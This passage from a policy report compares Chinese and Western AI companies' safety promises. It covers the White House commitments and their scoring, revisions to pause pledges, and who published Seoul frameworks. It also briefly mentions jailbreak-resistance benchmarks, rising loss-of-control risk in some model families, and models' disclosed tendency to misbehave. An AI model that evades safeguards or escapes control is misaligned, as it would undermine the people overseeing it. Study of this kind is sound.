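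Permission to restrain competition also doesn't guarantee that companies will do so. Ling Chen, in *China’s Economic Involution*, examined Beijing's campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous price-cutting. Carmakers registered new cars as second-hand to sell them more cheaply without openly breaking pricing rules. Local governments kept supporting their favoured manufacturers because Beijing also judged them on growth. Chen found that companies did not take the car association's 2023 rule seriously as competition intensified. RAND's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025) likewise expects any relief from the campaign to be brief, as in earlier campaigns. AI has fewer leading companies than the car industry, which should make it easier to supervise. Chen makes the same point about food delivery, where regulators could deal directly with a handful of large platforms.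 But local governments also invest in AI, and training a model is easier to hide than selling cars.

### Which promises need this advantage

Most of the promises Chinese and Western companies have made do not need an antitrust exemption. The Chinese pledge commits companies to test their models, protect data and disclose risks, and each can do this without knowing what its rivals are doing. American companies made similar promises at Seoul, apparently without any antitrust challenge. Sharing information about vulnerabilities requires more legal care in the United States, but companies there already share some.

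| Promise | Does it depend on rivals? | Difficulty in the United States | Difficulty in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models and publish results | No | Little | Little |
| Share information on vulnerabilities | Partly | Some, mostly from uncertainty | Probably little |
| Delay one's own model | No | Little | Little |
| Delay releases or pause together | Yes | Serious without a new law | Serious in the text, probably small with high-level approval |

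State backing would matter most for a joint pause or a joint delay of releases, but Chinese companies do not appear to have agreed to either. The December 2024 pledge and its revision contain no such promise. Press accounts of the two 2026 pacts on AI agents do not mention one, and the November pact calls for faster deployment. A secret agreement is possible, but it could not reassure outsiders.

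The Chinese government has reasons not to sponsor a pause. MIIT is responsible for ambitious AI adoption targets, and a pause by Chinese labs alone would let American ones get further ahead. Washington similarly worries that a pause by American labs alone would help Chinese ones, which is why Amodei's plan ends with global coordination. Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 avoided the antitrust problem because it involved no agreement with a rival, but it did not bind anyone else.

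Each government would find a pause more attractive if it included labs from both countries than if it covered only its own. But China's advantage would then be much less useful, because the American labs would still be agreeing with competitors to limit output. MIIT's approval could protect Alibaba or DeepSeek in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still need an American law that allowed or required them to take part.

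## Western voluntary promises since 2023

Most Western safety promises bind each company separately, so antitrust law has seldom obstructed them. They also have a longer record than the Chinese pledge, and outsiders have examined it in more detail. The first major set was eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

### What the companies promised the White House

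Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

The first commitment is to have internal and external testers red-team models for dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. This is more specific than the Chinese promise on testing, which doesn't mention weapons. Companies also promise to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments are to label AI-generated audio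 and images, report publicly on what models can do, research risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already on the market. A signatory could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its word. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

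The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Like the Chinese pledge, the document names nobody to monitor compliance and sets no penalty for violations.

### Scoring the sixteen signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues published the first comprehensive assessment of the White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

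The 16 companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged about 40%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.) The second-weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where companies averaged 34.4% and eight scored zero. This is more surprising, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it.

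Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every danger listed in the commitments. They were also the only two with a clear arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies received credit without making such models. The companies that did make them averaged 83.9%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models.

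A company could score low without having broken a promise, because only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when other conduct worked against them, so a high score may hide a broken promise. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents them from detecting child sexual exploitation.

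The 53% average therefore measures published evidence, and companies may have kept a larger or smaller share of their promises. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much of this work the companies would have done without the commitments. The large developers may have scored well because they already had safety teams and published long technical reports.

Even so, anyone can compare what Nvidia has disclosed about insider threats with Google's record. Nobody has published a comparable scorecard for the Chinese pledge, and CAICT's website of 43 practices has too little detail on individual companies to support one.

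### Promises to pause

None of the White House commitments requires a company to stop developing a model. Companies made promises of that kind in their own safety frameworks, beginning with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In a typical framework, the company promises that if a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, it will put specified safeguards in place before going further.

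In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that regularly assesses AI companies, reported in its *AI Safety Index* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered cases where a model needed stronger protection than the company could provide. If another model still in training proved at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was its name for safeguards against criminals, terrorists and other attackers, but not states specifically targeting the company.

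Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The old promise already had an exception, in a footnote to version 2.2, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government for regulation. In version 3.0, this concern about rivals became the main reason for the policy's new structure.

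The new policy still promises delays in two situations. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it must contain the risk at least as well. Anthropic would lose relatively little by delaying in either situation, because it has either a comfortable lead or careful rivals. Under the deterrence test, the promise now applies mainly when the gain from breaking it is small. The second condition is also hard to meet, since one close rival that publishes no evidence would release Anthropic from the promise to delay.

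Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said its tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It added that Washington had become less interested in regulation and that the strictest security measures seemed impossible without government help. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

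According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Strictly speaking, it probably had not. The policy always allowed amendments, and Anthropic says that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. But a promise to pause is valuable because it binds a company later, when pausing has become expensive. A company that can rewrite the promise as that moment approaches has the same problem as the Stuart kings, whose lenders knew that nobody could make the kings keep their word.

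OpenAI and Google DeepMind both revised their safety frameworks in early 2025 to take account of what other developers do. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Its April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and confirm that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, said the company might pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

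"Weakened" describes these two changes better than "voided", since both companies kept their thresholds and safeguards. The institute makes the same charge against Meta in its summary but doesn't specify which words changed.

The institute also found that the same four companies had once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Competition from less careful rivals is a weaker excuse for this change, because a company can decline defence contracts without falling behind in research.

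### Costly decisions that no promise required

Nine months after saying that it could not commit to the strictest measures alone, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' abilities to other work, including alignment.

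The six-week pause in pretraining probably set Anthropic back a good deal against its competitors. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Amodei also said that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision.

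The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, which makes its other statements somewhat more believable. But Anthropic hadn't promised to delay, so starting training in November would not have breached any commitment. It chose the standard and the length of the delay itself, and it can choose differently next time. The announcement also appeared in an essay that called for legislation, and the delay made Amodei a more persuasive advocate for such laws.

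An earlier dispute with the Pentagon is closer to an example of a company keeping a promise under pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The military had asked Anthropic to drop limits it had already stated. A Chinese company would probably find it much harder to refuse its own military.

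But Anthropic had trouble checking how others used its model. When journalists asked Amodei about the model's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He also said the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

### How outsiders find out

Published frameworks let outsiders see when a company changes its promises. Anthropic (2026) keeps every version of its policy online, often with the changes marked, so critics could compare the old and new wording on the day it changed. In October 2024 the company also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These were small failures, which a company has more reason to admit than large ones.

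Outside testers can find problems that a company would rather not admit. Amodei says that independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun work at Anthropic. They could see whether pretraining really did not start until January. Anthropic's policy also requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, has had the power to approve the choice of these reviewers. Anthropic still hires them, so they are less independent than a regulator would be.

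Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks a voluntary promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly advanced AI. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders resigned, and Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received close to that amount. The promise was unusually precise, and insiders and a journalist exposed the failure within a year. OpenAI suffered bad publicity but no legal penalty.

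Companies differ in how easy they make it for staff to speak out. Anthropic's policy rules out contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company.

Lawsuits can reveal more, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. Plaintiffs are filing more wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and others, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. These cases concern injuries rather than broken pledges, but emails about a rushed safety test could become evidence.

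Chinese companies also publish technical reports, and Concordia AI tests their models from outside. But Chinese journalists and employees run a greater risk than Western ones if they expose a large company, and a Chinese court is less likely to make the company disclose its records. The deterrence test's assumption that outsiders notice more breaches in the West therefore seems reasonable.

### The promises that now have laws behind them

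California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must not make false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out the framework. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

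SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework, but not for weakening it. A developer that makes a material change only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may therefore encourage cautious wording, since a specific promise is easier to break. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and it covers legal requirements in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore carry no penalty.

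The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Signing is optional and Meta refused, but the act's duties still apply to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

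For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53 would be $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue. SB 53 probably matters more for the disclosures it requires and the protection it gives employees who report concerns than for its fines.

Several of the White House promises now correspond to legal duties.

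| Promise of 2023 | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | Publish how risks are assessed, and follow it | Required for the most capable models |
| Share information about risks | Report serious incidents to the state | Report serious incidents to the Commission |
| Protect model weights | Publish security practices, and follow them | Required for the most capable models |
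| Reward outsiders who report flaws | No | No |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | No | Required |
| Report on models publicly | Required at release | Mostly reports to regulators and business customers |
| Research societal risks and use AI for social good | No | No |

The protection of model weights, where companies had the lowest scores, has gained the most from this because both laws now cover it. The two laws do less to restore the pause pledges. SB 53 never requires a company to stop developing a model. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European code promise to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable by criteria they set themselves. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. These powers are only a few months old, so it is hard to say how willingly the Commission will use them.

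In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want to endanger America's lead. Fortune (2026) described the order as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) described it as, on its face, a cybersecurity measure that included evaluations of AI models' cyberattack capabilities.

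On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them, Fable 5, had been publicly available for only a few days. The department cited national security. An earlier Anthropic system, Mythos, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 per run. Anthropic was allowed to restore the two models on 1 July, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

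Nineteen days without its best products probably cost Anthropic far more than a fine under SB 53 would. The order shows that Washington, too, can impose a heavy penalty on an AI company at short notice. But the government acted on its own security concerns and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Critics of the Chinese pledge say Beijing enforces whatever it happens to care about, and the same could be said of this order. It gives companies a reason to worry about cyberattacks, but little reason to honour a promise to reward people who report flaws, for example.

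By September the administration had returned to voluntary promises. Six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that month, but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company that skips an audit promised in the accord would break the law only if it had also promised that audit in its California framework or needed it to comply with the European act.

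## The Seoul commitments, signed by companies from both sides

Only Chinese companies signed the Chinese pledge, and no Chinese company made the promises to the White House. The Seoul commitments come closest to allowing a direct comparison, because companies from both sides signed the same text. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul.

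### What the signatories promised

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the Seoul commitments. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to give specific examples. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

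Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a framework. Checking the thresholds takes careful reading, since a company can name a danger without saying how it would recognise it. The promise to withhold a model is the hardest to check, because it applies only after a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders seldom see enough of the test results to know whether that has happened.

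The commitments also let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and keep details secret if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They apply only to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company whose models lag behind could argue that it has nothing to report.

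The commitments allow state involvement. Companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and should share with them the details they can't publish. Zhipu could therefore have written its thresholds with MIIT and shown the test results only to officials, but it would still have had to publish its framework.

### Which Chinese companies signed, and when

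Sources disagree about the number of Chinese signatories because the list grew. In May 2024 the UK government announced 16 companies, of which only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was Chinese. Singer's article of January 2025 mentions only Zhipu, which was correct at the time. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added more companies, including two from China, MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported MiniMax's addition the same day.

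The Paris summit opened three days later, so it would be unreasonable to expect MiniMax and 01.AI to have published a framework by the deadline, but Zhipu had almost nine months to publish one.

The chip maker Nvidia and the American start-up Magic also joined after Seoul, which brought the total to twenty. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI never signed. The three Chinese signatories are younger companies and make up a small, self-selected part of the Chinese industry.

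### Who published a framework

Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a safety framework by late 2025 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* likewise counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier.

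METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve companies in its December 2025 edition. METR is an American nonprofit that tests AI models and helped Anthropic develop the first such policy. Its list compares with the signatories as follows.

| Home of the company | Had published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
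| Europe | – | Mistral |
| South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | G42, Naver | Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | – | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Ten of the thirteen Western signatories had kept the promise to publish, but none of the three Chinese ones had. If the eight companies that failed to keep it were a random selection from the twenty signatories, they would include all three Chinese companies only about 5% of the time (8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but three companies are too few to show which of their shared characteristics explains the failures.

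Inflection and 01.AI, two of the eight, had an excuse, because neither was likely to build a frontier model after the summit. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before it, and 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said a month before his company signed that it would stop training the largest models. Zhipu and MiniMax don't have this excuse, since both kept releasing large models.

The Chinese figure had not improved by the middle of 2026. Zhang and colleagues kept it in the version of their paper they presented at a conference that June. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Z.ai still had not published a framework. No headline in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* from July to October 2026 mentioned one from any of the three companies. The newsletter would probably have covered the first framework from a Chinese signatory, so zero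 out of three is the best estimate for late 2026.

The overall figure of eight is less certain. According to the institute, Mistral still had no full public framework in June 2026, so at least two of the eight lacked one. METR's list remains the latest full count, but one of the other companies may have published a framework since.

Mistral's case also shows why the lack of a published framework doesn't prove that a company has none. Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to write a safety framework and give it to regulators, but not usually to publish it in full. A framework that only regulators have read could still influence how Mistral treats its models, but it would not satisfy the Seoul commitments.

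### What the published frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is the easiest of the commitments to fulfil. In an earlier edition from 2025, METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the published frameworks. The other companies had published a framework as promised, but had not said which capabilities would make a model too dangerous.

Having thresholds also doesn't guarantee a good framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found that a company adopting every rival's best practices would reach 54%, triple the median of about 18%. The assessment describes many commitments as so vague that outsiders can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

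The promise to withhold a dangerous model depends on who inside the company can stop a release. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found weaknesses at three signatories. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release if top executives objected. xAI has published thresholds, but no procedure links crossing them to a release decision, so the thresholds are "effectively non-binding".

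Thresholds have nevertheless affected at least one release. When Anthropic was about to launch Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. Zhang and colleagues note that the company activated stronger security for the model's weights and stronger safeguards against misuse. Outsiders knew about the threshold in advance, so they could compare it with what Anthropic did. No Chinese signatory has published anything that would allow the same comparison.

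But Anthropic released the model with added safeguards, so the episode did not test the promise to withhold one. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since made parts of their own frameworks depend on what rivals do. They can argue that the text lets them change their approach if they explain why. A critic could reply that they have weakened the most important promise they made at Seoul. Both are right, because the text contains a firm promise and permission to revise it.

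Western signatories therefore have a much better record on publication, but their lead is smaller on more demanding promises. The Chinese signatories never published thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have lowered them.

### The safety index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index compares nine companies on more than their frameworks, using 37 indicators in six areas. Institute staff gathered evidence until 3 June, and seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The table shows the overall results and the grades in three of the six areas.

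| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
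| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The six Western companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Almost all of this gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other three Western companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese average. Scores also vary much more among the American-owned companies than among the Chinese ones, with 2.01 points between Anthropic and xAI but only 0.41 between Z.ai and DeepSeek. Outside the top three, whether a company is Western is therefore a poor predictor of its score.

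Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is an even weaker guide to its score. Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, yet their scores differ by 0.01. Mistral and xAI signed and scored below Alibaba.

The Chinese companies compare best with the Western ones on current harms. This grade covers benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military use, so it depends more on how products behave than on what companies write. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta, and all three Chinese companies did better than xAI and Mistral. All three failed in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests.

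### How much of the Chinese grades comes from regulation

The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. This explains how Z.ai and Alibaba avoided an F for safety frameworks without having published a framework. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so they would not judge the companies purely by Western practices. In the previous edition, from December 2025, it reported that reviewers had commended Chinese practices that the law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

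Supporters of state guidance could welcome the remark, even though it sounds dismissive. If a rule makes a company label its images, the public gets the labels whether or not the company cares about them. A legal duty may also last longer than a chief executive's convictions. But China's binding rules barely cover the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. For those risks, the institute's reviewers were fair to describe leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI.

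The three Chinese companies operate under the same rules, so regulation cannot explain the differences among them. The institute says Z.ai is more transparent than its Chinese peers and has some useful systems for responding to incidents. Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek received no such praise, and its overall grade fell from D to F in half a year.

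### What the index can't measure

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest mostly on public documents, news reports and a survey that the institute sent to the companies. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not reply, and all four are in the bottom half of the table. A company that tests carefully but doesn't disclose it looks much like one that doesn't test. The institute acknowledges this problem, and acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are true.

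Some indicators also favour companies that take part in Western schemes. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the G7's reporting process, the European code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey and a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, but the Chinese pledge isn't on the list. The institute also organised the superintelligence statement, and Axios notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk.

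This bias is too small to explain why Z.ai scored 1.13 points below Google DeepMind. Information sharing is one of six equally weighted areas, so if reviewers gave each of its indicators the same weight, these five would determine about a twelfth of a company's score. Moving from an F to an A on all five would then add about 0.33 points.

The objection that some safety work is secret applies much more strongly to the index than to the count of Seoul frameworks. Tests that DeepSeek keeps private matter when judging whether its models are safe, and CAICT's mostly anonymous test results gave the reviewers little to grade. But the Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks, so a company that kept its framework secret broke that promise, however good the framework was.

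### How Chinese and Western models behave

Testing models directly avoids relying on company documents. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad, using benchmarks on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for what it could help someone do, and a safety score for how well it refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly. A risk index combines the two scores, so a very capable model can still have a low risk index if its safeguards are strong.

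The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, compared families of models. According to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then improved in every area except loss of control. Biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply in an American family, xAI's Grok.

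One of the benchmarks tests models against 31 jailbreak methods and scores their resistance out of 100. Only 40% of the models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. GPT and Claude were the only families that stayed above 80 throughout. On a set of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than four in five, while 35% refused fewer than one in five.

As in the index, two American developers are clearly ahead, and the rest of the field mixes Chinese and Western companies. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, so American bias is unlikely to explain its high marks for OpenAI and Anthropic.

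The monitoring also suggests that a published framework is a poor guide to how a company's models behave. xAI had published one by 2025, but Grok's risk of loss of control rose sharply during the year the report covers. MiniMax had not published one, yet its models became safer in three areas that year after an early peak in risk. Two companies are too few to prove much, but their results are a reason not to treat the Seoul count as a safety ranking.

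The family results are more than a year old, and every company in them has since released new models. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported the severalfold rise in risk indices a month later. A rise that large could easily have changed the order of the companies, so the 2025 results are not a reliable guide to the current ranking.

### Money and capability

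Western companies may have published more simply because they are richer. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre for AI models. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public that November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion. That was more than eleven times Z.ai's value at its listing.

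Wealth probably helps explain the risk assessment results. Testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory work takes biologists, volunteers and months of preparation, and a company short of computing power has less to spare for tests. But writing down thresholds costs very little. Magic, a small start-up, published a framework, while Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, has not, and money didn't help xAI much either.

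The Chinese signatories have a better defence in arguing that their models are not capable enough to be covered, because the commitments apply only to frontier models. Z.ai could say that its models have never matched the best American ones. That defence was weak by June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, although the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Cohere, Naver and G42 could have used the same defence with at least as much justification, but all three published frameworks.

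### Whether Chinese rules replace a framework

Defenders of the Chinese companies can also argue that they don't need frameworks because the state already manages the risks. Zhang and colleagues describe several relevant measures. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies. These sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies monitor their models in real time. Public chatbots must pass an assessment before release.

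A Seoul framework partly overlaps with the Chinese measures, since it should explain how a company will assess its models and respond to danger. But the Chinese measures don't require a company to decide in advance which abilities would stop a release. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the measures mainly address content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They recommend that Chinese regulators require both tests for catastrophic risks and safety frameworks, which would be unnecessary if the existing rules were enough. Four of the six researchers work at Chinese universities, so this isn't only a foreign criticism.

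CAICT's benchmark now covers frontier risks, so its tests might eventually replace part of a framework. A threshold would give the results consequences, but neither CAICT nor the company has said what score would be bad enough to block a model's release.

Western companies have also come under legal pressure. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The comparison for late 2025 is therefore more informative than a later one would be, because the twelve companies that had published frameworks by then did so before either law took effect. Some may still have acted because they expected the laws. In a 2027 count, it will be hard to separate voluntary compliance from compliance required by law.

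### A promise without Beijing behind it

More importantly for the argument about state backing, Britain and South Korea organised the Seoul commitments, and no Chinese ministry is known to have asked Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI to carry them out. The three companies' failure to publish shows how they treated a promise to foreign governments, but they may treat a promise to their own government differently.

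Supporters of state guidance can say that Chinese companies ignored the Seoul commitments because Beijing wasn't behind them, and point out that 18 of the 22 companies that had signed the Chinese pledge described their safety measures when CAICT asked. Critics can reply that those 18 companies did something much easier, because CAICT accepted general descriptions, while the Seoul commitments required thresholds that outsiders could later hold a company to.

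CAICT could settle part of this dispute by asking signatories to publish thresholds. In early 2025 it had already referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as models. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both pledges. If they published thresholds at CAICT's request after ignoring the same promise to the British and South Korean governments, that would be good evidence that state backing works. If they sent CAICT another general description, that would suggest that the ministry's influence doesn't extend to the more demanding promises.

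## Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 and other Chinese release decisions

Z.ai signed both the Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments, and in August 2026 it had a model it considered unusually good at hacking. The company usually releases its models as open weights, which anyone can download and the company cannot recall. Delaying a release for tests is a disadvantage in a fast-moving market, so Z.ai had to decide how cautious to be.

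### Two weeks in August

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company planned to publish them in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. Selected partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying open weights.

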